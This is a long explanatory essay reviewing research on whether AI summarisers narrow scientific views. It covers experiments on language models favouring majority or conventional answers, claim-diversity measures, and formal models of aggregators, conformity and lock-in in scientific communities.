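Each puzzle had 24 such clues. One answer fitted 23 of them, another fitted 22, and every other answer fitted fewer. Given the clues as bare logic, Claude Opus 5 found the best answer in 46 of 48 puzzles. The team also wrote the clues up as ordinary laboratory reports in which the answer that fitted 22 clues agreed better with what a biologist would expect. Given these reports, Claude found the best answer in 13 puzzles and chose the biologically expected one in 34. When the team rewrote the reports so that biology favoured neither answer, Claude found the best answer in 38 puzzles and chose the one that fitted 22 clues once.

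GPT-5.6 Sol was much less affected. It found the best answer in 31 puzzles when biology pointed the other way and in 37 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude improved greatly, to 44 out of 48, when the instructions asked it to set out the problem formally and told it that two laboratories had performed each experiment independently. The effect therefore depends on the model and the wording of the request.

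Of the tests on scientific material, this one comes closest to showing a pull towards the conventional view. It is not quite a pull towards the majority, because the expected answer depended on background knowledge, not on how many laboratories reported it. It is also debatable whether Claude was wrong. The two answers differed by one clue in 24, and a scientist who knows a lot of biology might reasonably give that clue less weight than everything else she knows. Zeevi and colleagues do not treat the answer with more clues as the more scientific one. They also took the expected directions from GPT-5.6 Sol's suggestions without having biologists confirm them.

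The harm would come if the model's expectations were out of date or wrong. Before 1787, a model with a chemist's expectations would have kept recommending phlogiston even if the evidence was slightly against it. A human reviewer would often have done the same, but expectations vary between reviewers, while everyone who uses the same model gets summaries shaped by the same expectations.

### Minority views in summaries of public opinion

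*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports the most direct evidence that models favour majority views. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. They had models summarise samples of different sizes. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and then rated a summary for how well it represented them, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for making policy. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions affected the result here too.

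The small model's scores correlate only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, although general-purpose language models did much worse as judges, at 0.20 or less. A more basic problem is that a lower score for minority opinions does not prove that a summary gave them less than their share. Suppose 270 people support a policy, 30 oppose it, and a 200-word summary divides its space proportionally. The opponents get 20 words. If they had five different reasons for opposing the policy, each reason gets about four words, and all 30 people could fairly complain that the summary barely represents them. The summary would still be faithful by the tilt formula, with $g = 1$. Part of the gap in scores may therefore come from the compression that any short summary involves.

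Some of these results should carry over to science. A summariser condensing many papers is just as short of space, and the models tested included GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scientists also used. In both settings, a divided minority is likely to lose the most coverage. The physicist's report, which gave "other proposals" a single sentence, would fit this pattern.

The test differs from summarising scientific papers in other ways. Each opinion counted equally, so a headcount was the right standard, but a scientific minority may deserve more or less than its share of papers, depending on its evidence. The opinions were also short statements by members of the public, with no equivalent of a large trial that should outweigh several small ones. Deep research tools usually summarise tens of papers rather than hundreds of comments, so they can give each one more space. Models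 have also been trained on a great deal of text about most scientific disputes before they see the papers. Zeevi and colleagues' puzzles suggest that this training could strengthen the conventional view, but it could also lead a model to mention a well-known rival view that its search had missed.

A comparable test on science would take a literature already sorted by position, with a known and uneven split, and compare each side's share of the papers with its share of the summary. None of the tests on scientific papers above did this. Al Kalbani and colleagues knew every article on their topic but did not sort them by position.

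Their work does bear on how the balance could shift before a model writes anything. They cite Poe and Dryer, who described a "missing middle" in literature reviews by AI. The reviews cited a few founding papers from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster from 2023 onwards, with little in between. Poe and Dryer blamed publishers' paywalls. The tools that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested also missed far more of the articles from 1995 to 2019 than of the recent ones, which fits the later part of that pattern. The search alone will therefore reduce the share of whichever view, majority or rival, relies more on papers from those years.

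### When a fringe view takes over

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, show how completely a model's answer can depend on its sources. They chose two physics topics: gravitational waves and the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces and has no accepted explanation. For each topic, physicists picked ten papers from viXra, an online archive for work outside the mainstream. The team uploaded the papers to a custom version of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.1 and told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to cite viXra.

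Two experts gave the custom version's answers 0 or 1 out of 10 on four of the five questions about the fine-structure constant, and gave ordinary GPT-5.1's answers between 6 and 10. When asked whether the constant can be expressed through the Madelung constant, a number from the study of crystals, the ordinary version answered that no relationship was known, while the custom version gave an exact formula. The custom version's answers were long and fluent, and Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that a non-specialist would doubt them.

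The summary presented only a view that almost no physicists support. The team had told the model to ignore everything else, so the result shows how little effort it takes to produce a summariser that behaves this way, not what a summariser does by default. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, writing the instructions took a few more, and nobody had to retrain the model. A newcomer who opened the finished tool would not see the instructions.

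Collins and colleagues expect ordinary models to repeat mainstream science most of the time, because it dominates technical material on the internet. On settled questions, this protects readers from fringe papers on viXra. Their first question about the fine-structure constant, whether some deeper law of physics could explain it, was less settled. The physicist's own answer was that we don't know yet. The ordinary GPT-5.1's answer was that the constant is unexplained but likely to follow from a deeper theory, such as one that unifies the forces. One expert scored that answer 10 out of 10, and the other scored it 6.

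## How wide a range of claims language models offer

Even if each summary is fair, a community can still end up with too little variety. For example, 30 laboratories might ask the same tool what binds the electrons in high-temperature superconductors, and each might get a paragraph that covers the rival explanations fairly. If all 30 paragraphs rely on the same three experiments, none of the laboratories will hear about a fourth. Several research teams have therefore measured how much answers vary when many people ask about the same thing.

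### Counting claims as ecologists count species

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims a model's answers contain. They worked in four steps.

1. They sent each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, such as a request for an essay on it.
2. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, split each answer into single claims.
3. Software sorted the claims into groups. A claim joined a group only if it and some member of the group each implied the other.
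4. The team computed the Hill-Shannon diversity of the groups, a measure that ecologists use to compare how varied the species in different habitats are.

Many other studies of variety use a similarity score, which mostly reflects whether two sentences share a topic. The statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not get 0.94 on one such score, where 1 means identical. The rule in step 3 counts them as different claims, as it should if the aim is to detect disagreement.

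If $p_i$ is the share of all claims that fall in group $i$, the Hill-Shannon diversity is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy, which grows as the claims spread more evenly over more groups. Taking its exponential converts it to a number of claims. Four equally common claims have an entropy of $\ln 4$, so they score 4. If one claim makes up 0.7 of the total and three others 0.1 each, the entropy is about 0.94 and the score about 2.6. These four claims offer as much variety as about 2.6 equally common ones.

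The same measure can show how much variety a summary loses by favouring the majority view. In an earlier example, 60% of papers favoured magnetic fluctuations and four rival explanations had 10% each, which gives a score of 3.4. A summary with a tilt of $g = 2$ gave magnetic fluctuations 90% and each rival 2.5%, which lowers the score to 1.6. Although this summary mentions all five explanations, it offers less variety than one that gives equal weight to just two.

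The score also depends on how many claims a team collects, because rare claims keep turning up as a sample grows. Wright and colleagues estimated how complete each sample was, mainly from how many claims appeared in it only once or twice, and trimmed the samples until they were about equally complete across models.

### More varied than before, less varied than a web search

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025 on 155 topics, collecting 1.7 million answers that contained 70 million claims. Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones. GPT-5's score for variety was more than five times GPT-4o's. Alibaba's Qwen was the only one of the four model families that did not show this rise.

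Every model still scored below a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for the topic's name. The web pages averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the best model, averaged 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages on a topic, so the comparison is not very informative about any one reader. But when different people open different pages, more claims circulate among them than if they had all asked GPT-5.

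Models answering from memory averaged about 940, and the same models averaged about 1,600 when they also received passages from the top 20 search results. That is encouraging for science, since most tools that answer questions about a literature use retrieval. But Wright and colleagues partly shuffled the passages, so different requests drew on different material. A tool that gives every user the same top-ranked papers would probably gain less. The gain was also larger for topics from countries whose search results were more varied.

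Larger models offered less varied claims. Models with up to 8 billion parameters scored about 24% higher for variety than medium-sized ones, and those with at least 27 billion scored about 20% lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements about a topic. Size probably doesn't explain all the differences between models, because GPT-5 came first and is probably large, although OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

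The choice of topics limits how far these results apply to research. Of the 155 topics, 125 were people and events from 12 countries, such as Napoleon and the Soweto uprising, and the other 30 were broad subjects such as democracy and renewable energy. A few of the topics are bitterly disputed, but none is a research question on which laboratories are pursuing rival answers. The score also gives a rival theory no more weight than a date of birth. A summariser could give a thousand different details about superconductors, attribute superconductivity to magnetic fluctuations in every answer, and still score very well.

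### Many right answers, few given

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* counts how many different correct answers models give to questions known to have many. It tests ten models on questions about well-known people and about mathematical proofs.

For each of six professions, the researchers asked every model for an article, a biography, a poem, a quotation, a story and just a name, 100 times each. The 6,000 answers about physicists named only 70 of the 1,077 people on Wikipedia's list. All 100 of Llama 4's articles about a well-known physicist were about Stephen Hawking. Together, the models named 2% of the listed composers and 24% of the listed women philosophers, the lowest and highest shares among the six professions.

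For the proofs, each model attempted nine mathematical problems ten times each. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but the models repeatedly gave Euclid's. Models from different companies sometimes gave different proofs. For Fermat's little theorem, Google's Gemini models used induction, while OpenAI's models tended to derive it from a more general theorem of Euler's.

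The researchers are concerned with the effect of similar answers across many users, as when a whole class asks about a famous physicist and every student hands in an essay on Einstein. They accept that a standard answer is often what a user needs. Reading one article about Hawking leaves nobody worse off, and Euclid's proof is a good proof.

Users could get much of the missing variety by asking for it. Ten separate conversations produced 2.9 different valid names on average, but a single conversation in which the user kept asking for a different person produced 8.2. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the wording but not the person named. A scientist who already suspects that there are other explanations can therefore get a model to list more of them, but a newcomer, who has the most to lose from a narrow answer, is less likely to know to ask.

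### How much people would vary

A finding that models repeat themselves means little unless we know how much people would repeat one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and concluded that different models give strikingly similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

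Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to be less alike, and collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that addressed the same question with clearly different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them passed the similarity threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

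They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in about 80% of the 750 answers, and many other images appeared less often. By the measure Wright and colleagues used, the answers contained the equivalent of 6.2 equally common images. Some models had replied with a list of several metaphors, and without those replies the figure fell to 1.9, so how narrow a model looks can depend on whether it offers a list.

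Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, do include a human baseline, and their questions are closer to real disputes. They took 195 *New York Times* debates, each with several invited essays, and had five models from different companies write about the same questions. In the human essays, 65.3% of the main arguments had no close match in the same debate, compared with 3.4% in the models' essays. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer trying to achieve total sterility, an argument that two of the nine human writers had made.

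The newspaper's editors presumably invited writers who would disagree, so a random group of Americans would probably have repeated one another more. But the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. When Kim and colleagues asked for essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model recovered about half of the human arguments. All five models together recovered 98% of the arguments that more than one person made and 68% of those that only one person made. If the same is true of scientific questions, asking for variety will recover the well-known rival ideas but often miss the idea that only one laboratory is working on.

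### Few claims, or few errors?

A short list of claims may simply be accurate. If a question has a single right answer, a model that always gives it scores 1, and a higher score indicates mistakes. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats variety on factual questions as the main way for a model to fail. Rare claims are also the most likely to be false. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies which found that models are more likely to make things up about concepts that appear less often in their training text. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), settings that make a model's output more repetitive also tend to make it more accurate.

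Hill-Shannon diversity does not distinguish rare true claims from false ones. Suppose one model makes four true claims equally often, for a score of 4. A second model makes the same four claims 60% of the time and spends the other 40% on 20 false claims, equally often. It scores about 15, although it adds no true claims. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, and they say that diversity needs to be considered together with accuracy. Errors could therefore explain part of the lead that small models had over large ones, and part of the lead that web pages had over everything else.

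Errors probably don't explain all of the variety in small models' answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* counted only people who really are well known in the profession the models were asked about. The smallest of its ten models, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, still gave the most variety, with 4.0 valid names in ten answers. Gemini 3 Flash, a far more capable model, gave 1.9. But when the researchers kept pressing the small model for new names, 71% of the names it produced were invalid, and it once offered Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher.

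A scientific community needs variety among claims that the evidence has not ruled out. To measure it, experts would have to mark each claim as established, open or refuted, and only the open ones would be counted. Neither study did this, so one could not tell from a low score on a research question whether a tool had left out open claims or refuted ones.

*Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) notes that agreement among several models can be useful when they have reached it independently. Commercial models, however, learn from much of the same text.

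### Models that learn from one another

Text written by models ends up on the internet, and developers train later models on it. Hodel and West tested whether a group of models withstands training on such text better than a single model does. They split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among up to 16 copies of a small model. In each round, every model trained on its share of the text and wrote continuations of a set of passages. The researchers then shuffled all the continuations together and divided them among the models for the next round.

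Each group's score was its perplexity on genuine Wikipedia text, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. The single model led early but quickly got worse. The group of 16 started worst, because each member had seen so little text, and improved over time. The group of four was best over ten rounds, but in a run of 20 rounds a larger group was best. With models almost three times the size, the best group after ten rounds had 16 members. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with original text in every round helped the single model most, but a group still did better in the long run.

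Hodel and West suggest that a model gains little from its own output, which only repeats what it already has, whereas another model's output may contain something it has lost. How much the models differ therefore matters more than how many there are. Two identical models trained on all the text got worse much as a single model did, and a pair from different families did better than a pair from the same family.

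The experiment measures how well very small models preserve a body of text, whether or not the text is true. Developers of commercial models also keep adding new human writing, and much more than a tenth. The result applies to models trained on other models' output, which is separate from the feedback between a summariser and the beliefs of the scientists who consult it.

Scientists who use several commercial models may get less variety than Hodel and West's results suggest. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to research in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They had 12 leading models from four providers propose hypotheses in two areas of natural science, and the proposals converged. They suspect the cause is the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, which would favour familiar ideas, but the experiment does not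 isolate the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism applies here too, because competent answers to one narrow question will resemble each other, as would many scientists' own proposals.

Uneven use reduces the variety further. If a field uses four tools that differ, and one handles 80% of the questions while the other three share the rest equally, the field has the equivalent of about 2.1 equally used tools by the Hill-Shannon measure.

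## What happens when every scientist consults the same summariser

If all the scientists in a field learn about it from one summariser, even a perfectly fair summary changes who knows what. If Asha, Ben and Carla had all read one accurate summary of every result, Carla would have heard about Asha's bad luck and stopped testing the better method. In the bandit model, a complete and faithful summary that everyone reads has the same effect as a complete network, so the Zollman effect can occur without any bias. A summary that favours the majority might make false agreement even more likely. This is hard to observe in a real field, so most of the evidence comes from models of how beliefs spread.

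### A go-between who reports only true results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds policy makers and a propagandist to the bandit model. The policy makers have credences but run no experiments. They start out doubting the new method, and each hears from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to all the policy makers only those that make the new method look worse than the old one. The tobacco industry did something similar in 1954, when it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. In the model, the scientists work honestly, the propagandist does not influence them, and every result that reaches the policy makers is real.

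The new method is better, and the scientists usually come to agree that it is, but under many settings the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite.

Suppose 20 scientists each run ten trials of a method that succeeds 55% of the time. About 26% of these studies will have more failures than successes, which gives the propagandist about five misleading studies per round. Each has, on average, three more failures than successes, and together they contain about 16 extra failures. An ordinary scientist's results contain, on average, one extra success. By this rough calculation, a policy maker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists for their honest reports to outweigh the ones the propagandist selects. If she notices when the same study reaches her twice and counts it once, nine scientists are enough.

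When each study has 1,000 trials, fewer than one study in a thousand would point the wrong way, so the propagandist has few misleading results to choose from. Adding more small studies can help the propagandist, because it produces more misleading results while each policy maker still listens to the same few scientists. A long debate among the scientists can also help the propagandist, so the slow agreement that protects scientists in Zollman's model may harm the public.

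Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a well-meaning journalist who is the policy makers' only source of information and reports one result for each side in every round. This false balance never made the policy makers more accurate than reporting two random results or all of them, and under many settings it made them much less accurate. They still moved towards the truth, because the results favouring the better method were stronger on average, but they did so more slowly. Literature reviewers and lecturers can introduce similar distortions when they choose which studies to present.

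A majority-favouring summariser would behave differently from both. The propagandist always supports the same wrong method, whereas the summariser supports whichever side has more results, which is usually the right one. With 20 studies like those above, unfavourable results outnumber favourable ones in only about 8% of rounds. With three studies, the figure is about 21%. Leaving out the less common side would therefore usually help scientists agree on the better method sooner. It would do the most harm when only a few scientists were still testing that method, which is also when a community is most likely to abandon it.

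Another difference is that the readers here are scientists rather than policy makers. Scientists go on producing evidence that could correct a misled policy maker, but a misled scientist may stop testing the method, which leaves less evidence in the method's favour for the next summary. Weatherall and colleagues cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which the biased results go to scientists. Well-connected scientists did best in that model, the reverse of Zollman's result.

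### Scientists who prefer to act like their peers

In 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made student doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Other doctors still rejected the practice. Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, suggest that the wish to act like one's colleagues was part of the reason, and they add this wish to the bandit model. A scientist values method A at

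$$u_A = k(a-b) + q_A,$$

where $q_A$ is her estimate of how often A succeeds, $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of her contacts who used A and B in the last round, and $k$ is how much she cares about conforming. She values B in the same way, with $a$ and $b$ swapped, and uses the method with the higher value.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten scientists in randomly drawn networks, choosing between a method that succeeded 55% of the time and one that succeeded 50% of the time. When $k$, the strength of the scientists' wish to conform, was 0.0005, everyone ended up using the better method in 96% of runs. When $k$ was 0.1, this happened in 55% of runs. Scientists who care mostly about matching one another are about as likely to settle on one method as the other. The odds get worse with more options. When $k$ was 0.5, groups chose the best of three methods 34% of the time and the best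 of five 19% of the time, roughly what they would get by picking at random. Groups with no wish to conform found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

In this model the scientists see their contacts' choices directly. A summary that exaggerated the majority would add to the pressure to conform. Suppose a scientist correctly believes that B succeeds five percentage points more often than A, but six of her nine contacts use A and three use B. If $k$ is 0.007, she needs an advantage of more than 4.2 points to use B, so she uses it. If she instead reads in a summary that the split is seven to two, she will need an advantage of more than seven points, and will use A although she knows it is worse.

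Conformity also hides disagreement. With $k$ at 0.1, all ten scientists used the same method in 99% of runs, but they also agreed that it was the better one in only about 16%. A summariser works from published papers, which mostly reflect the methods scientists use. The literature it summarises would therefore look unanimous even when several scientists had private doubts.

The shape of the network matters more when scientists conform. With $k$ at 0.1, a ring settled on the better method 87% of the time and a wheel only 57%. The scientist at the centre of the wheel influences all the others but is also under pressure to conform to them. A summariser that repeats the majority view to the whole field is in a similar position. Weatherall and O'Connor note that a central figure who feels less pressure could help a good idea spread. They give the example of Princess Caroline, who had two of her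 daughters inoculated against smallpox in 1722, after which the practice spread quickly among the English nobility.

Conformity is sometimes useful. In another of Zollman's models, scientists get one piece of evidence each and can share only their opinions, so following the majority lets them pool what they know. Weatherall and O'Connor argue that this benefit mostly disappears when scientists can share data and keep collecting more. But they also found that in a complete network whose members sometimes ignored the pressure to conform and tried the method they believed in, strong conformity improved the results because minority beliefs lasted longer.

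### A model of an AI aggregator

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback between a population and an AI system that learns from it. The paper starts from the DeGroot model, which is simpler than the bandit model. Each person starts with one number, such as an estimate of how much of the binding in a superconductor comes from crystal vibrations. In every round, she replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers held by the people she listens to. If everyone is at least indirectly in contact with everyone else, all the numbers converge to a single value under mild conditions.

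They then add an aggregator, which stands for the AI system. Let $p_i(t)$ be the belief of person $i$ in round $t$, and $a(t)$ the aggregator's output. From the first round on,

$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t),$$

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-\beta_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t) + \beta_i\,a(t).$$

The training weight $\alpha_i$ is how much person $i$ counts in the aggregator's data, and the weights add up to 1. Persistence, $\rho$, is how much of its old output the aggregator keeps, so it updates slowly when $\rho$ is high. Reliance, $\beta_i$, is how much person $i$ follows the aggregator, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight person $i$ gives to person $j$. The aggregator only recombines what people already believe.

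Everyone's starting number is equally reliable, so the best possible estimate is their average. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the value the community settles on. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this final value is always a weighted average of the starting numbers, so the aggregator can do harm only by changing how much each starting number counts.

### A worked case

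In this example, ten physicists listen to one another equally. Seven start at 0, meaning that vibrations contribute nothing to the binding, and three start at 1. The best estimate is 0.3. The aggregator gives the seven 90% of its training weight, as a summariser with a tilt of about $g = 2.6$ would for a 70% majority, so its first output is 0.1. Reliance and persistence are both 0.5.

| Round | Each physicist's belief | Aggregator's output |
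|---|---|---|
| Start | Seven at 0, three at 1 | None yet |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first round, the physicists average their beliefs and reach 0.3, the right answer. In the second, each of them moves halfway towards the aggregator, while the aggregator moves halfway towards them. They all reach 0.2 and stay there, so the aggregator has created a learning gap of 0.1 where there would have been none. Each minority physicist's starting belief counts for 6.7% of the final answer instead of 10%, and each majority physicist's counts for 11.4%.

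For any reliance $\beta$ and persistence $\rho$, the gap in this case is

$$0.2 \times \frac{\beta}{\beta + 1 - \rho}.$$

With a reliance of 0.1, the learning gap shrinks to about 0.03. If persistence rises to 0.9, the gap grows to about 0.17, because the aggregator keeps more of its lopsided first output. The example shows how a biased aggregator creates a learning gap, but it does not illustrate the paper's best-known result, a theorem about speed in which slow updating is an advantage.

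### Two groups that mostly talk among themselves

Scientists often hear more from their own school of thought than from others. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore divide the population into a majority and a minority, and let $h$ be how many times more likely a link is within a group than between groups. Even without an aggregator, this segregation gives the majority too much influence, because its members have more contacts. With seven physicists in one group, three in the other and $h = 5$, the majority's starting beliefs count for 80% of the final answer instead of 70%.

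The table shows the learning gap that their formulas give for these ten physicists when reliance is 0.1 and persistence is 0.5.

| Segregation ($h$) | No aggregator | 90% of training weight on the majority | 40% of training weight on the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full mixing) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

When both groups rely on the aggregator equally, the majority's final influence is an average of the influence it would have had without the aggregator and its share of the training weight. With seven physicists against three, the majority's influence without the aggregator can never exceed about 84%, however segregated the groups are. An aggregator that gives the majority a larger share of the training weight than that always widens the gap, and the gap grows with segregation. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for majorities of any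 size.

Favouring the minority has a less regular effect as segregation rises. When the two groups mix well, there is little to correct, so extra weight on the minority introduces an error. At moderate segregation, the extra weight offsets the majority's advantage. At very high segregation, the groups hardly listen to each other, so the aggregator becomes the main link between them and its bias dominates. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever the minority gets more than half of the training weight and reliance on the aggregator is low enough.

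An aggregator that counted every physicist equally would narrow the gap at any level of segregation, as long as both groups relied on it equally. So the model is not a general argument against shared summaries. A faithful summary can give a minority more influence than personal contacts would.

### How fast the aggregator updates

Nobody knows exactly how segregated a field is or how much each group relies on a tool. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any range of training weights would narrow the learning gap in every plausible case, covering a range of segregation that extends to high values and every combination of reliance in the two groups. They prove that such a range of weights exists if the aggregator updates slowly enough for its persistence to exceed a threshold, which is at least 0.5. If the aggregator updates faster than that, no range helps in every case.

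The speed at which the tool updates can matter in the example of the ten physicists. Let $h$ be 5 again, and let the aggregator count everyone equally. Suppose the majority has a reliance of 0.01 on the tool and the minority has a reliance of 0.9. With a persistence of 0.5, the learning gap is 0.13, compared with 0.10 without the tool, because the minority physicists soon replace most of their own information with the tool's output, and the tool then retrains on their new beliefs. With a persistence of 0.95, the gap is only 0.05, because the tool keeps most of its first output, which counted everyone's original belief equally. In the worked case, keeping the first output did harm because that output was lopsided.

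An aggregator can fail the theorem's demanding standard and still help most communities. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that some range of weights improves learning in any community whose segregation and reliance are known. For the physicists in the table with $h = 5$, any training weight on the majority between about 7% and 80% would improve learning. The theorem also assumes a good deal of segregation. With groups of seven and three, the range of $h$ has to start above 4.7 and extend beyond 47, although Acemoglu and colleagues chose these limits to simplify the proof and do not think they are necessary.

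It's unclear how fast real summarisers update in this sense. A tool that searches for new papers with every question picks up changes in the literature almost at once, while a chatbot that answers only from its training data changes only when its developer trains a new model.

### One global aggregator or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single aggregator with specialised ones, using two topics and giving each group first-hand information about only one of them. Each local aggregator covers one topic and draws only on the group with first-hand information about it, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. Local aggregators narrow the learning gap on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with one global aggregator that has a single set of training weights widens the gap on at least one topic.

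In the model's units, the gaps on the two topics always add up to 1 under a global aggregator, so narrowing one widens the other. Under local aggregators they add up to less than 1, so at least one gap must be larger under the global aggregator.

This result depends on how the model handles people who know nothing about a topic. They start with a belief of 0, and everyone else averages that 0 in as if it were information. A global aggregator has to give both groups the same weights on both topics, so it can't ignore the uninformed group. Many real summarisers can at least partly ignore uninformed people. When a physicist asks a deep research tool about superconductors, it looks for papers on them, so its sources are mostly people who have studied them. A single tool that chose its sources well for every question would be closer to the local aggregators than to the global one. But some of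 its biases, such as a preference for highly cited papers, would still be the same in every field.

### If new evidence keeps arriving

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, nobody learns anything from the outside world after the start. Real scientists keep running experiments, but Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) find in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that new data need not correct the error. In their model, each person independently measures some quantity in every round and reports her belief about it to an AI system, which combines the beliefs and sends back the result. Each person then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her own belief. The AI likewise treats people's reports as independent evidence, although they already contain its earlier answers.

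Everyone's measurements therefore count again in every round. Whether this matters depends on how many people there are and how much they and the AI trust each other. Let $\lambda_1$ be the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI, where 0.1 means taking the other's stated certainty at a tenth of its value. With $M$ people, the community misses the true value with certainty if

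$$M\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

Above this threshold, the repeated counting raises people's confidence faster than new measurements can add information, so the earliest measurements dominate forever. Below it, the community always reaches the truth. If trust was equal in both directions, the threshold would be a trust of about 0.18 for 30 research groups using one tool, and 0.1 for 100 groups.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the final estimate is wrong, but the error will be small if the early measurements were good. Even then, people will be much too sure of the result. Scientists may also discount a summary they know contains their own work, or check it against the original papers. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking counteracts the effect, but don't settle which is stronger.

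In a second simulation, GPT-4.1 Nano played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority had access only to what those 100 people believed. In a run about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. The question has no agreed answer, so the run shows how views can converge but not that they converge on something false.

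### What a single number leaves out

The model by Acemoglu and colleagues represents each belief as one number, with no measure of certainty. Someone whose estimate comes from ten years of experiments and someone who is guessing can both be at 0.3, and other people will treat them alike. The average can also be a view nobody holds. 0.3 would be a poor answer if different families of superconductors had different explanations.

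The model contains no decisions about research, which is a bigger problem for the worry about false convergence. Beliefs always converge, with or without the aggregator, so the model cannot show whether the aggregator affects how long rival ideas last. In the worked case, all ten physicists agree after one round, before the aggregator has influenced them, so it makes their agreement less accurate but no earlier.

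The gap could still affect research if scientists acted on their beliefs. Suppose the numbers are credences that a new method is better, and their average is 0.52, just high enough for everyone in the bandit model to test it. If a biased aggregator outputs 0.44 and, as in the worked case, the community settles halfway between, at 0.48, nobody would test the method again. A learning gap of 0.04 would have led to false convergence.

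### Putting a summariser into the bandit model

No published model seems to combine a shared summariser with scientists whose beliefs affect which experiments they run. Acemoglu and colleagues model an aggregator but no experiments, and in Qiu and colleagues' model, evidence arrives regardless of what people believe. Weatherall and colleagues include a go-between and experiments, but the go-between's audience runs none of them. Fazelpour and colleagues come closest to real research, but they use an NK landscape, where a strategy is a list of interacting yes-or-no choices. A scientist copies a neighbour's strategy only if it scores higher than her own, so a run of bad luck cannot make her abandon a good one.

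*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) mentions earlier work that combined bandit models with DeGroot-style averaging, so the parts for a joint model exist. A modeller would still have to decide what the summariser passes on. If it passes on every result and everyone reads it, the community becomes a complete network. If it reports only which method most scientists favour, its readers are closer to the conforming scientists in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

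The modeller would also have to decide how scientists combine the summary with what they already know. Suppose Carla had started with a credence of 0.9 in the better method. If she counts Asha's unlucky result once, her credence falls to 0.64 and she keeps testing. If she hears about it from Asha, reads about it again in the summary and mistakes the two reports for separate studies, her credence falls to 0.26 and she stops. Asha and Ben have already given up, so work on the better method ends.

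A useful simulation would vary how strongly the summary favours one method, the share of scientists who read it and the number of different summarisers in use, and count how often the whole community abandons the better method. Acemoglu and colleagues list using several aggregators with different training weights as an extension they have not yet studied. The results would depend heavily on how much scientists rely on the summaries, which a simulation cannot estimate. To measure this, researchers would have to ask scientists for their credences on an open question in their field, show them a summary, and ask again.

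## What happens when every scientist is told the best current method

A summariser can pass on ways of working as well as beliefs. When a scientist asks how best to study something, it may describe what the most successful laboratory does. If it gives every scientist the same description, they may all end up working the same way. The belief-averaging models can't show this, because a way of working consists of many choices that have to fit together. Researchers who study this danger use NK landscapes, which biologists first developed to study how genes work in combination.

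### A landscape with three choices

An NK landscape represents a research strategy as a list of $N$ yes-or-no choices and gives every possible list a score. Each choice makes a contribution that depends on how the scientist made it and on $K$ of the other choices. The score is the average contribution:

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i(d_i; S_i).$$

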